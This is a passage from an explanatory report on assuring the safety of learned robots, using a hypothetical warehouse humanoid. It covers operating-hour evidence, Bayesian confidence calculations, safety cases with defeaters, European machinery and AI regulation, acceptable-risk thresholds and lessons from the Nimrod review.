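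They consider such a claim almost impossible to justify. It requires that every failure was detected, that the probability of failure stayed constant, and that future inputs will occur with exactly the same frequencies as past ones, not just similar ones. For example, some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If that combination never occurred in the old application but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite its long record.

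Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, defend using operating hours as evidence under looser conditions. If a product has many rare, unrelated faults that its surroundings trigger at random, it will fail at a nearly constant rate regardless of the software's internal structure. They therefore require that the units be similar and operate in typical surroundings, with complete records of failures and hours of use.

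They try these rules on two disasters. The Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They roughly estimate that it had run for 50,000 hours without failure before the first incident, but even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, would have required 300,000. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance unit that they assume had worked on all 116 flights of Ariane 4. The new rocket accelerated harder sideways, which crashed both the main computer and its backup.

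Both claims would have failed under the rules, but the Ariane case also shows how hard the rules are to apply. The engineers had left some variables unprotected because they thought these were physically limited or had a large margin. To reject the old record, they would have had to know that the new flight path mattered. A warehouse company has the same difficulty when it buys a scanner with millions of hours of use in factories. Those hours are good evidence about the laser and its electronics, but little evidence about safety at a site where people step out from racks 0.8 metres ahead of the robot.

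### Software updates and new sites

According to Schäbe and Braband, a component usually counts as a different one after a bug fix. By that rule, the warehouse company would have to restart its count of test hours with every quarterly update, as would a staged deployment whose software changes between stages.

Zhao and colleagues offer a middle course, in which the assessor states how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old one. The self-driving car from their earlier example has completed its 69 million miles without a death. The warehouse column applies their formula to robots that have completed 830,000 injury-free hours:

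| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further hours for the warehouse robots |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 240,000 |
| 80% | 170 million | 2.2 million |

With 99% confidence, the hundred robots would need to run the new version for more than seven months, but the next update arrives after three. The company could wait until it has about 1.2 million hours on the old version, which would be enough to make up for the 1% doubt without further testing.

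With 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old version, the new version needs more testing than the old one originally did. Assessors had 90% confidence in the old version's design, but for the new one they have only the claim that it is no worse. An assessor who has examined the new design directly should use that evidence too.

The company has a better argument if it updates the learned controller but not the monitor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall failure rate might then stay roughly constant, because it depends mainly on the monitor. They call this a first approximation, since a new controller changes the situations the monitor has to handle. For example, if an update makes the robot take corners faster, the same monitor will have less time to stop it.

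The method also covers changes in surroundings. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of situations in the first period and 9% in the second, so they set 90% confidence that the second is no worse. In their example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the colder months replace about 120 from the warmer ones, and beyond a certain point, more driving in the colder months adds almost nothing.

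The order of the seasons matters, because a company that tests its robots in summer can't argue from this that its test hours apply in winter. Nor can it argue that they apply after it moves the robots to a warehouse with narrower aisles. It would have to collect new hours there or change the site so that the old hours apply.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

All these calculations treat each hour or demand as independent of the next. Real conditions persist, so a robot may work on a dry floor for months and then under a leaking roof for a week. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that if an assessor doubts that trials are independent, a long run without failures can eventually reduce her confidence.

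A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose she assigns 90% to a rate of one in 10 million hours and 9% to a rate just above one in a million, with independent injuries in both cases. The last 1% goes to a robot that is also too dangerous on average but injures people only in rare bad spells. If no bad spell occurs, her confidence that the robot meets the target changes as follows:

| Hours without a serious injury | Confidence that the robot meets the target |
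|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 3 million | 98% |
| 10 million | 97% |
| 30 million | 82% |
| 50 million | 38% |

At first, a record without injuries rules out a robot that is dangerous in ordinary conditions. But after 50 million hours, even a robot that meets the safety target would be expected to have injured about five people, so a record with no injuries fits better with unusually mild test conditions. A few isolated failures could even be more reassuring than none, because they suggest that failures do not come in clusters.

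The company can address this doubt by varying the conditions, for example by testing on wet floors and during the busiest weeks, and by waiting a full year before enlarging the fleet. A staged deployment that expands every month during a mild summer adds many robots but tests them only in that summer's conditions. A proven-in-use record from thousands of units in similar buildings also covers a narrow range of conditions.

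### Where the first 90% could come from

The best source would be a track record. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. If 29 earlier designs had all met their goal, the company could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such designs do. But showing that each of them injured at most one person per 10 million hours would have taken about 30 million injury-free hours per design. Makers of simple industrial safety devices might have records on that scale, but humanoid makers do not.

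Without such a record, somebody has to use judgement to choose a prior. Salako and Muhammad point to formal methods for questioning experts, which American nuclear risk assessments have used where data were lacking. These methods aim to make the judgement open and repeatable and to reduce bias, but they do not uncover a pre-existing true prior.

Critics can fairly object that the required test hours depend on the assessor's stated confidence in the design. An assessor who states 95% instead of 90% needs no test hours at all, and a company selling robots would prefer the higher figure. Confident assessments have also been badly wrong; *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Strigini (2023) raises the possibility that leaving the assessor's confidence unstated protects the process from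 some kinds of corruption.

Defenders reply that anyone who approves a robot before it has 3 million test hours is already trusting the design, and that putting a number on that trust lets others challenge it. The company can also repeat the calculation for every starting confidence that a reasonable assessor might hold. If starting at 90% would justify deployment and starting at 50% would not, the test hours cannot settle the decision, which depends on the assessor's judgement of the design.

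Even well-founded 90% confidence leaves a 10% doubt, which can account for most of the average failure probability, as it can for a system with two channels. Strigini (2025) suggests looking for a backup claim that would hold even if the main one were false. For the warehouse robot, a low top speed and a light arm could support one, because they would limit injuries even if the assessor were wrong about the monitor.

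## What counts as enough evidence to deploy?

The warehouse company now has a hazard list, a reliability calculation, a proof, simulation results and some operating hours. None of these alone shows that the robots will seriously injure at most one person per million working hours. Somebody has to explain how they support that claim in combination, and then decide whether they are enough to deploy the robots.

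### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case sets out that explanation. The safety-case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for autonomous systems with learned components use three elements. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the robot stops before it touches anyone". Evidence consists of facts, such as test results, and the argument explains why they support the claim. A claim stated without justification is an assumption.

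No test can support a claim as vague as "the robot is safe", so the author divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. The author often replaces a claim about safety with one about meeting requirements, and must then show that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. The robot that stopped correctly for a dummy at 1.3 metres met its requirements, but they were not valid in a warehouse where people step out 0.8 metres in front of it.

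The author also records defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial in which the robot slid into the dummy. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim, such as every trial having taken place on a clean floor. The author can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the robot or a narrower claim. Bloomfield and colleagues would like to calculate how much each remaining doubt lowers confidence, but they call this a research topic. In many cases somebody has to judge whether a doubt still matters.

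Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be "indefeasible", which means that no doubt remains that could reasonably overturn its conclusion. They also want the amount of evidence to depend on both the machine and the decision. Putting five robots in one aisle is a smaller decision than sending 10,000 to warehouses across a country, even if the robots are identical.

### A safety case for the warehouse robot

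Suppose the company uses the stronger brakes and faster safety controller from the proof, and also limits the robot to 0.75 metres per second beside the racks. At that speed the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and stop, and travels 0.15 metres. Somebody walking towards it covers 0.48 metres in that time. The total is 0.63 metres, so the robot stops before it reaches a person who steps out 0.8 metres ahead, if we ignore the length of the person's arms.

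The main claim is that in this warehouse, with its present racks and software, the robots cause at most one serious injury per million working hours. Five branches support it, with invented figures:

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Recorded reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The hazard list leaves out nothing that injures people often | Two teams together found 46 of an estimated 50 hazards | Both teams had the same training |
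| Stop function | Equipment failures cause at most 0.04 serious injuries per million hours | Component data and the level d calculation | Dust can halve the braking although no part has failed |
| Monitor | The robot gets a stop command whenever somebody comes too close | A proof of the program and 30,000 rig trials without a failure | The scanner cannot detect people above its beam |
| Simulation | The robot hits at most 5 in 100 of the people who step out from the racks | Simulated encounters, plus 60 staged trials without a hit | The staged trials did not include anyone running |
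| Field data | No overlooked hazard has a large effect | 830,000 hours without a serious injury | The weather was mild, and the software has changed since |

About 100 people step out from the racks per million working hours. If the robot hits five of them and one collision in ten causes a serious injury, collisions cause 0.5 serious injuries per million hours. Equipment failures add 0.04. Under a limit of one, that leaves 0.46 for everything else, including hazards that nobody listed. Only field data can show whether those hazards stay within 0.46, and only when combined with the assessor's 90% starting confidence in the design.

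The figure of 100 people is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from watching how workers use the aisles, and it can change whenever a manager rearranges the goods. Neither a proof nor a test rig can support it. If the true figure were 200, step-outs alone would cause one serious injury per million hours and use up the whole allowance.

The scanner can count these people. At the expected rate, the hundred robots would record about ten per quarter. The company commits in the safety case to withdraw the claim and slow every robot down if the count reaches 20 in a quarter. It will also withdraw the claim at once if a robot touches anybody the scanner did not detect, even if the contact leaves no bruise, because that would show that the monitor has a significant blind spot.

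On the first day there is no field evidence, so the first version of the safety case can justify only a small deployment with extra protection. A lower speed limit can provide that protection without the weaknesses of a supervisor with a stop button. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warn that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective because they come to depend on the automation, tire of alarms and lose skills they no longer practise.

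### What the main rules accept

The company can choose how to organise its own safety case, but standards and laws also set conditions. They differ in what a maker has to show and in who has to check it:

| Rule | What the maker has to show | Status | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A complete safety case for an autonomous product | Voluntary; third edition published in 2023 | An independent assessor, who may work for the maker |
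| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing, because it is guidance on AI and functional safety | Published in 2024 | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | That AI in a safety function meets set requirements | Still a draft in 2025 | Not compulsory by itself |
| EU Machinery Regulation | That the machine meets essential health and safety requirements | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Compulsory for some listed products, including certain learned safety components |
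| EU AI Act, for machinery | Risk management, data quality, documentation and monitoring after sale | Due by 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation | Follows the Machinery Regulation |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | A safety analysis, physical tests and credible simulation | In force since 2022 | Compulsory, by an approval authority |
| UN guidelines on automated driving | Much the same, including credible simulation | Not binding; a general regulation was due for a vote in June 2026 | Compulsory under binding UN rules in countries that approve vehicles before sale |

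UL 4600 comes closest to the approach described above. According to the National Academies, makers who follow it support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning, and update the documents as the product changes. The standard sets no maximum injury rate, so a maker has to choose and defend one.

TR 5469 helps engineers sort AI technologies by how well existing safety methods fit them. Some can go through the usual process, some need additional methods, and for the rest nobody can yet say which methods would be enough. The report contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a robot against it. A successor project, TS 22440, is meant to supply those requirements.

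#### Learned safety components in Europe

Under the Machinery Regulation, makers can assess most machines themselves. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that always need an outside assessor. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. Makers of a second group of products can avoid outside assessment by following an official European standard that covers the relevant requirements, according to a British government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

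The warehouse robot's scanner and safety controller run fixed programs, so neither is self-evolving. The learned guardrail that recognises leaking bleach is harder to classify. Its network stops changing when training ends, as is true of the vast majority of AI systems in use, according to the testing company Intertek (2025). But Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that a fixed model may still count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. The law firm Gowling WLG likewise concludes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that any machine learning in a safety function will need outside certification.

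Intertek sells assessments and would profit from this reading. The phrase "self-evolving" also describes a network that keeps learning more accurately than it describes a fixed one. But the broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a fixed network can still fail under new lighting, and nobody can write a full specification for it. Official guidance has not settled the matter. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission had published four chapters of its guide by November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the one about AI in safety functions. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

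The European Union's AI Act was originally going to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed this. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific machinery standards exist, makers can use the AI Act's standards to show they comply.

The new requirements will cover AI intended to protect people or whose failure would endanger them, but only in products already on the Machinery Regulation's lists for outside assessment. A maker cannot avoid the requirements by calling a guardrail a convenience feature if its failure would endanger somebody. According to the Department for the Economy's memorandum, the British government expects few machines to qualify at present.

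Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that moving machinery out of the AI Act leaves workers without AI-specific protection until 2028. Its example is a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The gap is real, but it would exist even if machinery had stayed in the Act, because the same law postponed the Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation has some relevant rules. For example, Gowling WLG notes that a machine with self-evolving behaviour has to stay within defined safety limits as it learns.

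#### Credible simulation for vehicles

European makers of fully automated vehicles may use simulation as evidence if they show their simulator is credible for that purpose. They must document how they manage and check the simulator, compare its results with physical tests, and describe the remaining uncertainty. The UN guidelines follow the same approach.

These are sensible conditions, but a simulator's accuracy in rare crashes remains hard to check. Zhao and colleagues add that testers lack a rigorous rule for when they have run enough scenarios, which may limit how useful such tests are in a formal safety argument. An outside assessor can check whether the maker has been honest about these gaps, but she has no extra data to fill them.

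### Proof, a bound on risk, or comparison with people

Researchers also disagree about what a safety case should try to show. Work by He and colleagues distinguishes proof that a system is safe in every scenario, proof that its overall risk is below a limit, and estimates from tests.

If engineers can prove that a system is safe in every case, they don't need to find out how often a rare case occurs, such as a person stepping out from the racks. This works well for the warehouse robot's stop, where the engineer can write down the speeds, distances and delays.

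Proof is much harder to apply to a whole robot among people. The difficulties include the heavy calculations and excessive caution that He and colleagues point to, as well as deciding what to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby examined "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal that combines a safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. They conclude that it addresses only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system. The missing steps include hazard analysis and checking the requirements, which they consider some of the most difficult and failure-prone.

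He and colleagues prefer to prove a limit on the remaining risk. Let f(x) be 1 if scenario x ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. The goal is then to prove that

E[f(x)] < θ

where E is the average over all scenarios, weighted by how often they occur, and θ is the highest acceptable risk. The robot may fail in some rare scenarios as long as the total stays below θ, and engineers can lower θ as they improve it.

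About one in 1,000 people the warehouse robot meets steps out from the racks. The robot hits 5% of those, or one in 20,000 of all the people it meets. It fails the stricter test because some scenarios end in a collision. But its failure rate is half the limit of one failed stop in 10,000, which is all the company's injury target requires.

The main difficulty is the weighting. If twice as many people start stepping out from the racks, the robot is right at its limit, even though the proof contains no error. Assuming reasonable worst cases for human behaviour helps, but somebody has to decide which cases are reasonable. The paper by He and colleagues is also a research plan, not a report of a robot that already has such a proof.

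Others rely on comparing robots with people doing the same job, as Waymo does with crash rates. The great advantage is that an injury counts even if nobody foresaw its cause. The comparison requires no model of the world or list of hazards, and the public can understand the result.

Evidence from deployment arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk. Interpreting it also requires a fair human benchmark, which many robots lack. A person carrying boxes might drop one on a colleague's foot, but a 129-kilogram humanoid doing the same job could also fall on the colleague, which a human worker would hardly ever do with that much weight. A company could compare total injuries before and after it introduced the robots, but with a few dozen machines it would wait many years for an answer.

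For a robot like the one in the warehouse, the company can combine approaches. It can prove that the stop works under stated assumptions, estimate the risk from cases outside them, and later compare the injuries the robot causes with those caused by forklifts. The maker of a household humanoid can prove much less, so it has to rely more on the estimates.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

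All three approaches need a standard of success. Even someone who wants proof for every case has to decide which cases to leave out. The limits cited by He and colleagues are one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. They differ so much partly because a dropped parcel is far less likely to kill someone than an aircraft failure.

In one survey on self-driving cars, half of the respondents would accept a crash risk of five in ten million per head of population. The survey alone cannot show whether their view should prevail over that of the other half.

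European approval rules for automated vehicles give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million operating hours, though a maker can justify a different figure. At an average of 25 miles an hour, this is one death per 250 million miles, compared with about one per 92 million miles on American roads in 2013. At 60 miles an hour, it is one per 600 million miles. Setting the limit per hour rather than per mile therefore holds faster vehicles to a stricter standard for each mile they drive.

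How acceptable the warehouse company's target of one serious injury per million hours seems also depends on how it is expressed. The hundred robots work 400,000 hours a year, so if they only just meet the target, they seriously injure one person every two and a half years. If 200 people work near them, each has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious injury every year, or about 8% over a 40-year career. A manager might accept "one per million hours" while a worker refuses "8%", although both describe the same robots. If the company expanded to 10,000 robots, it could meet its target and still seriously injure 40 people a year.

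Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally have to tolerate, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Employers still have to reduce lower risks where this is reasonably practicable. The tenfold difference is a value judgment, based on the view that people who are paid for their work and trained for its dangers can accept more risk than passers-by.

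Engineers can estimate how many injuries a slower robot would prevent and how many deliveries it would delay. Deciding whether the delay is worthwhile involves the people who bear the risk, and they may not be the ones who benefit from faster deliveries. The safety case should therefore say who agreed to the safety target, and the warehouse workers have a strong claim to be among them.

### When the authors already believe the system is safe

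The most serious criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

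*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, blames the manufacturer BAE Systems, the defence ministry's project team and the technology company QinetiQ for missing design flaws that had been in the Nimrod aircraft for decades. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best chance to discover those flaws. Many of those involved treated it as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe after more than 30 years of flying. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

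The long flying record was weak evidence about the risk of a fire that required a leak, a hot surface and a gap in the insulation at the same time.

#### Would an independent assessor help?

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which supported it without having properly read BAE Systems' reports. Independent review is of little use if the assessor lacks time, access to the original data or the power to withhold approval.

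An assessor can do better by working before she sees the maker's conclusions. If she lists the warehouse robot's hazards herself before reading the maker's list, the overlap lets her estimate how many hazards both have missed. If she reads the maker's list first, she will probably think of the same hazards. She should also come from a different background, such as warehouse work instead of robotics. The maker usually pays her, which gives her a reason to be lenient, so it helps if somebody else chooses her.

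#### Arguing the other side

Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt and suggest writing a counter-case, an attempt to refute the claim. For the warehouse robot, a second team would have to make the strongest case it could that the robot will seriously injure somebody within a year. Making that case would lead the team to look for dusty floors and people on shelves.

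Authors who write their own defeaters can choose ones they know how to answer, so the company should have someone else write them and decide when an answer is good enough. A counter-case protects people only if an unanswered objection stops the deployment. The Nimrod documents openly marked many hazards as unresolved, and the project still went ahead.

#### Field indicators

Warning signs from the field can correct a safety case even if everyone who wrote and assessed it was overconfident. For example, the company can count how many people step out from the racks each quarter and treat a count of 20 as a warning. At the expected rate of ten per quarter, the count would reach 20 by chance only about once in 70 years, so false alarms would not be a great burden. If the true rate doubled, it would reach 20 in about half of all quarters. The company would typically notice within six months, and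 in that time the extra step-outs would cause about 0.1 serious injuries. Detecting the change from injuries alone would probably take many years.

The count works well because the company knew what to measure. It gives no information about the woman on the shelf, so the company also needs reports from workers and recordings from separate sensors. Managers who depend on the robots may be tempted to raise the limit as the count approaches 20. That is harder to do if the company writes the limit and the consequence into the safety case before deployment, and if the robots send their counts directly to the assessor.
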